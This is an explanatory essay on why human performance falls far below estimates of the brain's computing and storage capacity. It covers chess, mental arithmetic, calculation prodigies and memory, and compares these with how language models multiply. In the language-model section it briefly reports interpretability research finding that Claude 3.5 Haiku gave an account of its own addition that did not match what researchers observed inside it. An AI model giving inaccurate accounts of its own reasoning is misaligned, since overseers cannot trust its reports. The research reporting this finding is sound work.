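# Human performance and the brain's capacity: chess, mental arithmetic, memory, and what "human level" means for AI

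## What it means to perform below the brain's capacity

Human performance on a mental task is how well a person does it on a particular occasion. The brain's capacity is the estimated amount of computing and storage it provides. On many tasks, people seem to perform far below that capacity. A common estimate is that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 (a million billion) operations a second, yet most adults use pen and paper to multiply 47 by 86. The gap matters to people who build or forecast artificial intelligence (AI) because they use "human level" as a unit of measurement, and it is not obvious whether they mean human performance or the brain's capacity.

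The blogger Scott Alexander described the puzzle in 2017 in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on Slate Star Codex. One of his examples is a chess player who loses to fool's mate, the fastest possible checkmate, in which the player exposes the king with two careless pawn moves and the opponent checkmates with the queen on move two. The player's brain is the most complex object in the known universe, but the player does not appear to be using all of it. Most people can catch a ball without effort, but Alexander added that they cannot multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. He cannot always remember a sixteen-digit card number himself, although one estimate puts the brain's storage at 2.5 petabytes.

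Alexander explained this with an analogy. A girl has a $5,000 gaming computer, but her parents have locked it so that it runs only Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of blocks inside the game, and it manages only a couple of operations a second, however fast the computer's processor is. Alexander suggested that brains may be so specialised for swinging through trees that playing chess takes a comparable amount of emulation. Weak players would then be running a laborious imitation of a chess computer, while masters would use much of the brain's processing power directly, which would fit their reports of simply seeing patterns on the board. He thought the same of calculation prodigies, children who multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. In his view, everybody has the capacity to do this, but only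 a few people can use it.

Driving, another of Alexander's examples, fits worst. It consists of recognising objects and moving among them, which is about as close as a modern task gets to what the brain evolved to do. People should therefore be uniformly good at it, but he thought they plainly were not.

The analogy also makes a questionable assumption. A gaming computer contains a fast multiplier because engineers put one there, and it doesn't follow that a brain has one. Neurons may carry out an enormous number of small operations every second without there being any convenient way to combine them to multiply 47 by 86. In that case, the prodigy has built a way to multiply rather than gained access to one that was already there.

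### Five levels

When people discuss how good humans are at something, they tend to conflate several quantities. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is simple enough to illustrate them all. Suppose an adult plays twenty games against a careful opponent while cooking dinner.

| Level | Meaning | In noughts and crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary performance | What a person does on a given day, with whatever attention, time and practice they bring | Draws 17 games, loses 3 |
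| Own best | What the same person manages when rested, attentive and using everything they have learned | Draws all 20 |
| Demonstrated ceiling | The best result any trained human has achieved so far | Draws all 20 |
| Hardware capacity | An estimate of the computing or storage the brain's tissue provides, whatever the task | About 10^15 operations a second |
| Task optimum | The best result possible for any player or machine | Draws all 20, if the opponent makes no mistakes |

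The dinner-time score is invented, but in the real game two players who make no mistakes always draw. A draw is therefore the task optimum, the demonstrated ceiling and a person's own best, and more brainpower could not improve on it. Hardware capacity differs from these three measures because its unit is operations, not results. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses. Even at a thousand operations per game, a machine doing 10^15 operations a second would run through them all in about a quarter of a microsecond, so a shortage of computing does not explain the mistakes made over dinner.

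The blogger at Second Thoughts notes that Stockfish, a free chess program, would easily beat Magnus Carlsen, and asks whether this is because computers are really good at chess or because people, even Carlsen, are bad at it. The answer depends on how far the demonstrated ceiling in chess lies below the task optimum. A machine's victory shows that it is possible to play better than the best human, but not how much better.

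### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, how the speaker uses it on a real occasion. Someone who knows English well can still lose track of a long sentence when tired or distracted, and such lapses are not evidence of gaps in their knowledge of the language.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction so that it also applies to machines. They define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student succeeds by cheating or fails from anxiety despite knowing the material. In another example, which bears directly on Alexander's arithmetic, a student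 fails to solve a problem in her head but succeeds once she has pen and paper. She knew the method all along but presumably ran out of working memory, the small store that holds items in mind while a person uses them.

The distinction mainly separates a person's ordinary performance from their own best. It doesn't fit exactly, because the student's best unaided effort still falls short of what she knows. "Ideal conditions" can also be defined too generously. Anyone who knows the rules of chess could work out the best move in any position with unlimited time and paper, so every beginner would count as having the competence of a perfect player. The idea is useful only if the conditions are ones a person could actually have. It doesn't help with the remaining levels, because the demonstrated ceiling usually belongs to someone else with years of training, and hardware capacity is not knowledge.

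### How Moravec and Carlsmith estimated the hardware

The roboticist Hans Moravec wanted to know when computers would be powerful enough to do what a brain does. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it comparatively well and robot-vision programs already did something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals edges or movement in one patch of the image. Robot programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. So:

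100 instructions × 1,000,000 patches × 10 images a second = 10^9 instructions a second

Moravec estimated that matching the retina's processing takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, or 10^14 instructions a second. He thought the 1997 chess match between the computer Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov supported this figure.

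Each of these steps can change the answer greatly. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, examined them in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts. He pointed out that the retina does more than find edges and movement. For example, it anticipates motion and adapts to changing light. Artificial neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells would need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second) for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. However, predicting a cell's every pulse may be harder than performing the cell's function.

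Scaling from the retina to the whole brain is no easier. The brain is equivalent to 1,000 to 10,000 retinas by number of neurons, but 100,000 to a million by number of synapses, the connections between neurons. Moravec's estimate for the retina therefore implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the brain, and the estimates from neural networks imply 10^16 to 10^20.

Carlsmith calls this approach the functional method. It starts with a part of the brain whose work a machine can already do, then scales the machine's computation up to the whole brain. In a companion summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he also applied it to the visual cortex, using an image-recognition network for comparison, and estimated 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. He admitted that two of the inputs were "very made-up".

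He put more weight on the mechanistic method, which counts signals. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and on the estimates he found most plausible, each receives 0.1 to 1 pulses a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 pulses a second across the brain. If modelling the effect of each pulse takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought simple models of when neurons fire would fit in the same range.

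The limit method starts from the brain's energy use. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, the information in one choice between two equally likely options. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough for at most 7×10^21 erasures a second. This number is an upper limit on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain only if every useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit and a single FLOP can replace it. Carlsmith found both conditions plausible but not certain.

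The final approach, the communication method, compares how fast brains and computers move information. Carlsmith reported two estimates based on it without vetting them. One is 10^14 FLOP/s or less, and the other is between 10^16 and 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

His overall judgement was that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance of needing more than 10^21. For one particular kind of model, with a unit for every neuron and every synapse, he spelled out his probabilities:

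| FLOP/s needed | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | about 15% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | about 30% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | about 30% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | about 20% |
| Above 10^21 | about 5% |

The familiar figure of 10^15 is thus the middle of a very wide spread. Moravec's 10^14 sits comfortably inside it.

### Tissue and ability

Carlsmith used an analogy to explain what it means for an amount of computation to be "enough" to match the brain. He imagined someone who wants to build a bridge out of bricks and can study only a steel bridge, which stands for the brain. By working out how many bricks would do the job of the steel, the builder can learn that 100,000 bricks would suffice, but not the smallest number that would. It also makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to.

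Counting a machine's parts can also give a wrong estimate of its computing speed. Carlsmith tried it on the V100, a computer chip whose speed engineers know. The chip has about 2×10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second, so assuming one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2×10^19 FLOP/s. Its actual speed is about 10^14 FLOP/s, 200,000 times less. Someone who did not understand brains might similarly overestimate their computing speed by counting synapses, though a count at the wrong level of detail could also produce an underestimate.

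Even if the 10^15 estimate is right, it predicts almost nothing about how well a person plays chess. Carlsmith's estimate comes with the condition "given the right software", and a person who has never studied chess doesn't have that software. Moravec argued that a computer of 100 million MIPS could imitate a human, but that a human cannot imitate the computer, because people do general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction a second. By his numbers, the brain's capacity is more than fourteen orders of magnitude greater than what a person can do by deliberate calculation.

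The definition of capacity in Carlsmith's appendix helps explain how this can be. It defines a computer's capacity as the FLOP/s needed to match anything useful that an arbitrarily skilled programmer could make it do. For the V100 this gives the correct 10^14. Applying the definition to a brain requires deciding what counts as programming. If it means talking, reading and training, the brain's own methods of learning set the limit. The limit could be far higher if programming means adjusting the cells directly, but Carlsmith saw no easy way to say where adjusting a brain ends and rebuilding it into a different device begins. Everything people have achieved at chess or arithmetic came through teaching and practice. Their best performances are therefore a poor guide to what the same tissue could do under a better programmer. Hardware capacity is likewise a poor guide to what teaching can achieve.

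### Candidate explanations

Four explanations for the gaps are worth testing against particular tasks.

- Emulation: the brain does unnatural tasks slowly because it must build them out of machinery that evolved for other tasks.
- The serial bottleneck: people can carry out only about one deliberate mental task at a time, however many neurons work in parallel underneath.
- Lack of practice: most people have spent very little time on the tasks at which they look worst, and a lifetime on seeing and walking.
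- Lapses: people fail to use knowledge they have, through tiredness, haste, nerves or distraction.

These explanations make different predictions. If lapses cause the gap, it should lie between a person's ordinary performance and their own best, and it should shrink when they have a good reason to concentrate. If the cause is lack of practice, training should bring ordinary people much of the way to the demonstrated ceiling. A serial bottleneck should appear in every kind of deliberate task, and even champions should have to work around it. If the cause is emulation, the gap should not appear in tasks the brain evolved to do, which is why driving bothered Alexander. Several of these causes could easily affect the same person doing the same sum.

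### Two questions about AI

Alexander raised his puzzle while asking how fast AI will pass through the human range, from beginners or weak performers to the best humans. If champions use much more of the brain's capacity than beginners do, that range could be wide, and AI might take decades to cross it. If champions perform far below the task optimum, the task itself gives no reason to expect AI progress to slow once it reaches their level.

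Researchers often compare an AI system's result with a human baseline, the human score on the same test, but that baseline might be almost any of the levels that people reach. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of how people do on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, is unusually explicit that its average scores reflect what paid online workers typically do at a given rate of pay, not whether any human can solve the puzzles. Machines can also perform below their capacity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format and limits on output among the things that can affect a language model's performance. As *Just aware enough* (2026) recounts, the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that a fair comparison has to account for such constraints on machines as well as on people.

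## Mental arithmetic

Working out 47 × 86 takes four facts from the times tables and a few small additions. Nearly every adult has learned these, yet many get the answer wrong without something to write on. Arithmetic is a good test case because nobody disputes the right answer and anyone can list the steps.

### One multiplication, step by step

The usual school method multiplies 47 by the 6, then by the 80, and adds the two results.

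| Step | Working | What has to stay in mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 6 = 42 | 2, and a carried 4 |
| 2 | 4 × 6 = 24, plus the carried 4 makes 28 | 282 |
| 3 | 7 × 8 = 56 | 282, 6, and a carried 5 |
| 4 | 4 × 8 = 32, plus the carried 5 makes 37 | 282 and 3,760 |
| 5 | 282 + 3,760 = 4,042 | The answer |

The third column is most of the work when a person solves the problem mentally, though it takes no effort on paper. Between steps 3 and 4, the person is holding the 282, the 6 and the carried 5, and still needs the 4 and the 8 for the last product. That makes seven digits, about as many as most adults can repeat after hearing a list, and repeating a list doesn't require multiplying at the same time. Seeing the problem on a screen reduces the load to five digits, but step 5 brings it back up to seven and adds two more carries.

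Different mistakes in calculating 47 × 86, which is 4,042, produce different wrong answers. Someone who recalls 7 × 8 as 63 will get 4,112. Forgetting to add the carried 5 gives 3,542. Adding 376 instead of 3,760 gives 658. A quick comparison with 50 × 86 would catch 658 but not 4,112.

Zimmerman, Shalom and colleagues (2016), in *Arithmetic on Your Phone*, measured how often people slip on the single-digit facts. They released a free phone game, and within two weeks 513 people had solved more than 90,000 problems on it. For two different digits multiplied together, the results roughly fit two straight lines:

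time in seconds = 2.41 + 0.035 × product

errors in per cent = 1.56 + 0.211 × product

By these formulas, 7 × 8 takes 4.4 seconds, and players get it wrong 13 per cent of the time. The four products in 47 × 86 take 15 seconds in total. If errors are independent, a player gets all four right about two times in three, before any carrying or adding. Some of the time and some of the errors come from reading the screen and typing on a phone, so the formulas probably exaggerate how slow and unreliable recall itself is. But 43 per cent of the errors were the correct answer to a neighbouring entry in the times table, such as 63 for 7 × 8, so they were not just typing mistakes.

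Han, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Memory Updating and Mental Arithmetic*, gave 80 mental arithmetic problems to each of 47 people, mostly students at a university in Taiwan. They set no time limit but asked for quick answers. Participants got 91.7 per cent right when multiplying a two-digit number by a single digit, 86.1 per cent with a three-digit number and 72.7 per cent with a four-digit number. On two-digit by two-digit problems like 47 × 86, they got 59.6 per cent right. The best third of the group got 77.8 per cent of these right and the weakest third 40.3 per cent.

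These figures give a rough estimate of how much the extra memory load reduces accuracy. A problem like 47 × 86 contains two smaller ones, 47 × 6 and 47 × 8. If students get each of those right 91.7 per cent of the time, they should get both right 84 per cent of the time. Their actual accuracy on the full problem was about 60 per cent. The 24-point gap must come mostly from the final addition and from having to remember one result while working out the other.

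Han and colleagues also gave the students three memory tests. In one, the students saw digits in several boxes and had to keep track of their values as instructions such as "+1" or "−4" changed them one at a time. Scores on this test correlated fairly strongly with accuracy at multiplication (0.62). Scores on the other two, which only required remembering letters or the positions of dots, barely did (0.18 and 0.19). In a second experiment, a test of mentally moving dots, with no numbers involved, also predicted accuracy on the harder multiplications. The samples were small and correlations can't prove causes, but the pattern fits the table above. The difficult part seems to be replacing one item in working memory without losing the others.

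These students' errors rose steadily with the number of steps. Lapses of attention don't explain this well, because a bored or hurried student might slip on short problems as well as long ones.

### One part in 100 trillion

Dividing Moravec's upper limit for deliberate calculation by his estimate for the whole brain, both in MIPS, gives:

10^−6 ÷ 10^8 = 10^−14

By this estimate, a person calculating deliberately achieves at most 1 part in 10^14 of what the brain's tissue could support. Moravec's list of historical calculating machines puts calculation by hand in 1892 at 1.19 × 10^−8 MIPS, or about one instruction every 84 seconds, which lowers the ratio to about 1 in 10^16. ENIAC, an electronic computer of 1946, was about 240,000 times faster than calculation by hand.

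The ratio measures how little of the brain's capacity a person can direct at a problem of their own choosing. The rest of the brain is still active, since most of what a brain does has nothing to do with arithmetic. Even a person staring at 47 × 86 is recognising printed shapes, staying upright and ignoring the traffic.

Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape in which arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands, chess is in the foothills, and movement and social life are the peaks. He compared the advance of computers to rising water, which flooded arithmetic first. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, the Second Thoughts essay about Stockfish and Carlsen, points out that the processor in a cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. It briefly gives the emulation explanation, that people manage to multiply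 only by "repurposing the vast machinery of our brains" to handle one digit at a time.

Most players of the phone game spoke Spanish, in which "six times eight is forty-eight" rhymes and "eight times six is forty-eight" does not. Players answered 6 × 8 faster than 8 × 6, and two of the other three rhyming products showed the same clear advantage. Zimmerman and colleagues could not rule out a simpler cause: in each case, the answer also ends in the second digit of the question. If the rhyme is responsible, people store part of the times table the way they store a line of verse.

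### The demonstrated ceiling

The best-known mental calculator today is Aaryan Shukla, a sixteen-year-old from Nashik in India. According to Diario Panorama's *Tiene 16 años, ganó dos veces el Mundial de Cálculo Mental* (2026), he holds nine Guinness records and practises five to six hours a day. In December 2024 he multiplied ten pairs of eight-digit numbers in 2 minutes 35.41 seconds, or 15.5 seconds a pair. In April 2026 he divided ten ten-digit numbers by five-digit numbers in 28.81 seconds.

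Multiplying two eight-digit numbers digit by digit takes 64 single-digit products. If Shukla works this way, he did about four products a second in his multiplication record, plus roughly as many additions. The players of the phone game would take 15 seconds to do four products, so he multiplies about fifteen times faster than they do, while also doing the additions.

Shukla is not perfectly reliable. World Mental Calculation's *Mental Calculation World Cup 2024* (2024) reports that he won the multiplication event with 28 correct answers in ten minutes. He lost a point for each wrong answer and finished with 25, so about one answer in ten was wrong. In the official tables of the Mental Calculation World Cup, he scored 17 and 25 points in his two rounds of multiplication, a large difference for one person in one competition. He is also not clearly the fastest at everything. Wenzel Gruss of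 Germany won all five of his matches in the final group of an online Calculation League season, and Shukla came second.

| Level | Multiplying in the head |
|---|---|
| Ordinary performance | Students get about 60% of two-digit by two-digit problems right |
| Own best | Unknown for the students; Shukla's better World Cup round brought 25 points, the other 17 |
| Demonstrated ceiling | Ten eight-digit by eight-digit products in 155 seconds |
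| Hardware capacity | About 10^14 (Moravec) or 10^15 (Carlsmith) operations a second |
| Task optimum | Every answer right, as fast as the machine allows |

Eight simple operations a second is still only about one part in 10^13 of Moravec's figure for the brain. An extraordinary amount of practice has narrowed the gap by roughly one of its fourteen orders of magnitude.

### What training changes

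Rüdiger Gamm, a German mental calculator, was by his own account very bad at arithmetic at school. He took up calculation at about twenty, after coming across a method for working out the day of the week for any date, and then trained for up to four hours a day to compete on television. Pesenti, Seron and colleagues (1999), in *Basic and Exceptional Calculation Abilities in a Calculating Prodigy*, attributed his skill to efficient long-term memory, knowledge of calculation methods and good short-term memory.

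Much of what looks like calculation in Gamm's case is recall. He had learned tables of squares, cubes and roots, and could give the square of a two-digit number in little more than a second. A problem such as 68 × 76, which he had to work out, took about five seconds. He could repeat eleven digits, compared with seven for ordinary people, but his memory for letters was normal, so the ability he had built was specific to numbers.

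In 2001 the same group of psychologists compared Gamm's brain with those of six ordinary calculators, using PET, a scan that shows which areas are active. Everyone used areas involved in vision. This agrees with *Neural correlates of simple and complex mental calculation* (2001), which found that ordinary adults hold multi-digit numbers in a visual and spatial form of working memory. Gamm also used areas in the right front of the brain and the inner temporal lobes that are associated with long-term memory for events. The researchers concluded that he could store intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieve them quickly, rather than just using the same processes as the others more intensely. This reduces the load on working memory, which overflows during 47 × 86. However, a study of one expert is weak evidence, and a scan shows where the brain is active but not what it is doing there.

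A better method can relieve the same store without any unusual memory. The simplest one for this problem is to notice that 47 is 50 − 3. Half of 8,600 is 4,300, three 86s are 258, and the difference is 4,042. Only one intermediate result has to wait. Most World Cup competitors use some form of criss-cross multiplication, which works on any pair of numbers and produces the answer one digit at a time from the right:

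- Units: 7 × 6 = 42. The last digit is 2, carry 4.
- Tens: (4 × 6) + (7 × 8) + 4 = 84. The next digit is 4, carry 8.
- Hundreds: (4 × 8) + 8 = 40. The first two digits are 40.

This method uses as many single-digit products as the school method, but the calculator never has to remember 282 while working out 3,760, and each digit of the answer is final as soon as it appears. With eight-digit numbers there is far less to remember, since the school method would need eight long intermediate results.

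Abacus training changes how people represent numbers mentally. Many children in Asia learn to calculate on a physical abacus and later by imagining the beads. Frank and Barner (2012), in *Representing Exact Number Visually Using Mental Abacus*, studied such children in India. The children appeared to store the imagined abacus as a set of small pictures, one for each column. A competing verbal task disturbed them relatively little, which suggests that they calculated without relying on inner speech.

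Children who stay in abacus clubs may be the ones with a talent for it, so their skill doesn't show that ordinary children can learn the method. To avoid this problem, Barner and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format*, randomly assigned children to learn the mental abacus or not. They followed 204 Indian schoolchildren, aged five to seven at the start, for three years. The children who learned the mental abacus outperformed the others at arithmetic, but their working memory and other basic abilities did not improve. The method therefore works in an ordinary classroom, though children who began with better spatial working memory gained more from it.

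### Do prodigies use a capacity that everyone has?

Alexander suggested on Slate Star Codex that everyone has the prodigies' capacity. Snyder and Mitchell (1999) had already proposed something similar in *Is Integer Arithmetic Fundamental to Mental Processing?*, based on autistic savants, people with a striking skill alongside a developmental disability. They suggested that every brain could have machinery for very fast arithmetic that does some unknown job beyond the reach of introspection. Savants would then have access to it that other people lack.

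If higher-level processing normally hides the fast machinery, weakening that processing should reveal the skill in people who have never practised. Two small experiments tested this with magnetic pulses, which can briefly disrupt a patch of the brain through the skull.

*Switching Skills On by Turning Off Part of the Brain* (Young, Ridding and Morrell, 2004) tested 17 volunteers on memory, drawing, arithmetic and working out days of the week. Five improved on some savant-like skills during brain stimulation. *Savant-like Numerosity Skills Revealed in Normal People by Magnetic Pulses* (Snyder and colleagues, 2006) asked twelve people to guess how many items had just appeared on a screen. Ten guessed more accurately immediately after stimulation of the left anterior temporal lobe, near the left temple.

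These results give some support to the idea that suppressing one part of the brain can sharpen a judgement made elsewhere, but very little to the idea of a hidden ability to calculate. Estimating the number of dots on a screen is close to what the visual system already does, and nobody in either experiment gained a prodigy's ability to multiply. The samples were also tiny. There appears to be no large, direct replication of the dot-guessing result, and the closest to one is Young's work in a separate laboratory, which had mixed results.

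In *Neuroenhancement of High-Level Cognition*, Krause, Dresler and colleagues (2019) applied a weak, randomly varying electric current to the front of the head of a world champion calculator and found no significant change in speed or accuracy. Six postgraduates, mainly in mathematics and statistics, got 68 per cent of answers correct with a fake current but only 38 per cent with the real one. These results can't refute Snyder and Mitchell, because the method is meant to excite the brain, not damp it, and the team aimed it at a different area. They do count against the hope that a general boost to the brain will improve arithmetic. However, Krause and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments, with 25 and 32 university students, in which repeated sessions of a similar current improved the learning of calculation while the students practised.

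The rival explanation, practice and method, has better evidence. In the 1980s the psychologist James Staszewski trained college students to multiply in their heads. After about 300 hours of practice over two to three years, they could solve a problem like 59,451 × 86 in about 30 seconds, down from 130. Six of the most enthusiastic players of Zimmerman's phone game each solved over 2,000 problems in only two weeks and could then square three-digit numbers in under a minute. These players weren't typical, since they had chosen to spend hours a day on arithmetic.

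The World Cup results suggest that the skills are narrow. Kaloyan Geshev of Bulgaria came second overall and scored 61 points in his better round of square roots, but only 5 in his better round of multiplication. Johanna van Koningsveld of Germany worked out the day of the week for 51 dates in one minute, but scored only 1 point in multiplication. If great calculators had gained access to a general arithmetic machine, it would be odd for them to do so well at these tasks and so poorly at multiplication.

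One of the competition's surprise tasks is even clearer evidence against such a machine. Competitors had to find the difference between two products of five-digit numbers, such as (13,579 × 86,420) − (31,415 × 27,182). This takes 50 single-digit products, fewer than the 64 in the standard event, where the winner needed about twenty seconds per problem. Yet in ten minutes only two competitors solved at least two problems, and Shukla was not one of them. Doing the products separately would have meant storing a ten-digit number, so the most successful approach was to adapt criss-cross multiplication on the spot and keep track of totals that could turn negative. The competitors lost nearly all their advantage over ordinary people when they had to use a method they had not rehearsed.

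Some savants also have a method. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities* describes FC, an autistic man who adds four-digit numbers by treating them as seconds. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* gives his working for 1,728 + 2,932: 28 minutes 48 seconds plus 48 minutes 52 seconds makes 1 hour 17 minutes 40 seconds, which is 4,660 seconds. He had been fascinated by watches since he was eight. People's accounts of their own thinking can be wrong, but FC describes a procedure rather than an answer that simply comes to him.

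Practice explains how the champions calculate, and nothing in their performances so far requires a hidden multiplier. But practice doesn't explain who becomes a prodigy. Shukla's parents noticed that he was good with numbers when he was six, and most children would not practice five hours a day for years, however much anyone encouraged them. The abacus trial also found that some children gain more from the same lessons.

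### Language models and long multiplication

Nobody can open a brain and check whether it contains a fast multiplier, but we know that the hardware running a language model does. A language model is a program that generates text by predicting it one small piece at a time, and the chips it runs on do almost nothing but multiply and add.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Producing each piece of text takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 3.5 × 10^11 operations in all. The computer performs these operations reliably, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reported that GPT-3 itself got only 29.2 per cent of two-digit by two-digit multiplications right, about half the rate of the Taiwanese students.

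The chip multiplies the network's parameters by long lists of numbers that stand for the text so far, rather than multiplying 47 by 86 directly. To get the product, the network needs an arrangement of those operations that turns the symbols "47" and "86" into the symbols "4042", and it has to learn that arrangement in training.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59. The model used two parallel pathways learned in training. One estimated that the answer was somewhere in the low nineties, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1, which was not what the researchers had observed inside it.

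*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines how three smaller models represent numbers. Each number has a position along a line, which gives its size, and a position on each of several circles. On a circle that repeats every ten, 6, 16 and 36 all sit at the same point. Adding is then like turning the hand of a clock, and the point where the hand stops gives the last digit of the sum without any carrying.

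Combining a rough size with a last digit works badly for multiplication. It settles 36 + 59, but knowing that 47 × 86 is about 4,000 and ends in 2 leaves 4,002, 4,012, 4,022 and so on. The middle digits depend on every digit of both numbers, as the criss-cross method shows. The first digit can depend on the carries too: 4 × 8 is 32, which suggests that the answer begins with 3, but the carries raise it to 4. A model that writes the answer from left to right without any working must therefore deal with all the carries before it writes the first digit.

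Making language models larger was not enough to fix their arithmetic errors quickly. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 got 59 per cent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right.

Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, investigated whether transformers lack the capacity to multiply or just fail to learn how. They trained small models to multiply two four-digit numbers. Models trained only on questions and answers got less than 1 per cent right. Their training settled on a partial solution that never linked the distant digits that determine the middle of the answer. A model succeeded when its training included the written working at first and gradually removed it. Inside this model, the researchers found a structure that stored the products of pairs of digits and retrieved them later to compute digits of the answer. They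 also got a model to 99 per cent accuracy without showing it any working, by adding a training signal that rewarded it for keeping track of the running sum.

The successful models were no bigger than the ones that failed. They succeeded because of what they had learned to store during the calculation, which also explains most of the difference between Gamm and other people.

Larger models got past the difficulty mainly by writing out intermediate steps. If a model writes 47 × 6 = 282 before it goes on to 47 × 80, it can look back at the 282 instead of carrying it through a single pass of the network, much as Millière and Rathkopf's student uses paper. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, could multiply nine-digit numbers exactly. Models can also write code and have a computer run it, which makes multiplying even thousand-digit numbers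 routine. Leading models now do this routinely, so a test of their arithmetic has to specify whether they may use written steps or code.

### What models can tell us about brains

Language models show that the kind of gap Alexander described can exist. A model can run on hardware that performs hundreds of billions of exact operations for each word it writes and still fail at schoolchildren's arithmetic, because it has learned no convenient way to apply those operations to the sum. GPT-3 managed at best one two-digit multiplication per 10^11 operations. That is less extreme than Moravec's 1 in 10^14 for people, but it is still a tiny ratio, and for GPT-3 engineers know both numbers in the ratio.

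The models also fit the Minecraft analogy better than brains do. The computer running a model contains a fast multiplier, and letting the model run code is like the girl's parents unlocking the calculator. No experiment has found such a multiplier in the brain, and there is no obvious reason for one to have evolved, since exact multiplication of large numbers was of little use until a few thousand years ago.

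The models don't show that emulation explains the human case. Bai's small networks failed because of how they were trained, and better training fixed them, so their failure is at least as much evidence for lack of the right practice. People also get much better with practice. Emulation is a more plausible explanation for the gap that remains after practice, the thirteen orders of magnitude between Shukla's performance and the estimate for his brain. But the serial bottleneck could also explain that gap, since a person who must calculate one step at a time would be slow even with a brain well suited to each step. Mental arithmetic can't separate the two explanations, because it is both unnatural and strictly sequential.

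## Memory for numbers, cards and pictures

Alexander contrasted his forgotten card number with a brain capacity of 2.5 petabytes, enough to fill 2,500 one-terabyte laptop drives. The figure comes from *What Is the Memory Capacity of the Human Brain?* (2010), psychologist Paul Reber's short answer to a reader's question in a popular science magazine. Reber assumed that the brain has about a billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, or a trillion connections in all. He wrote that it might hold only a few gigabytes if each neuron could help store just one memory. But each neuron helps store many, which he thought raised the capacity "exponentially" to about 2.5 petabytes, enough for three million hours of television.

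He gave no calculation for that last step, and it is hard to construct one. Since 2.5 petabytes is 2 × 10^16 bits, each of his trillion connections would have to store 20,000 bits. Most estimates put the number of connections nearer 10^14, but even then each would have to store 200 bits. Sharing neurons among many memories doesn't lower this requirement, because a network's connections can't hold more information than it takes to describe all their states.

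### What a synapse can store

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, also counted connections, but they showed their working:

10^14 synapses × 5 bits per synapse = 5 × 10^14 bits

That is about 60 terabytes, which they round to 50. They consider even this a vast overestimate, because it assumes that any combination of synapse strengths would make a working brain.

The 5 bits come from rats. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used an electron microscope to reconstruct a speck of hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. They looked for places where one neuron's output fibre makes two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses have received the same signals at the same times, so if experience sets their strength precisely, they should be equally strong. Size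 is a good guide to strength, and in 17 such pairs the sizes typically varied by only about 8 per cent. Across the whole sample, the largest synapse was 60 times the size of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues counted two sizes as distinct if they were about 17 per cent apart, which gives:

number of sizes = log 60 ÷ log 1.17 ≈ 26

bits per synapse = log2 26 ≈ 4.7

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the rat data by a different method in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* and found 24 synapse sizes, give or take five, and 4.1 to 4.6 bits per synapse. Other parts of the brain may store less. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* reports only five sizes, or 2 bits, in the dentate gyrus, a neighbouring region. If that were typical, the total for the brain would fall to about 25 terabytes.

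Press coverage of the rat study revived the petabyte estimate. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* put the brain's capacity at around a quadrillion bytes, or one petabyte, although 4.7 bits at each of 10^14 synapses comes to about 59 terabytes. The tenfold increase is also doubtful. Scientists had previously distinguished three sizes of synapse, and going from three sizes to 26 gives nearly nine times as many sizes but only about three times as many bits. Bartol told the magazine that a precise figure for the whole brain was still a long way off.

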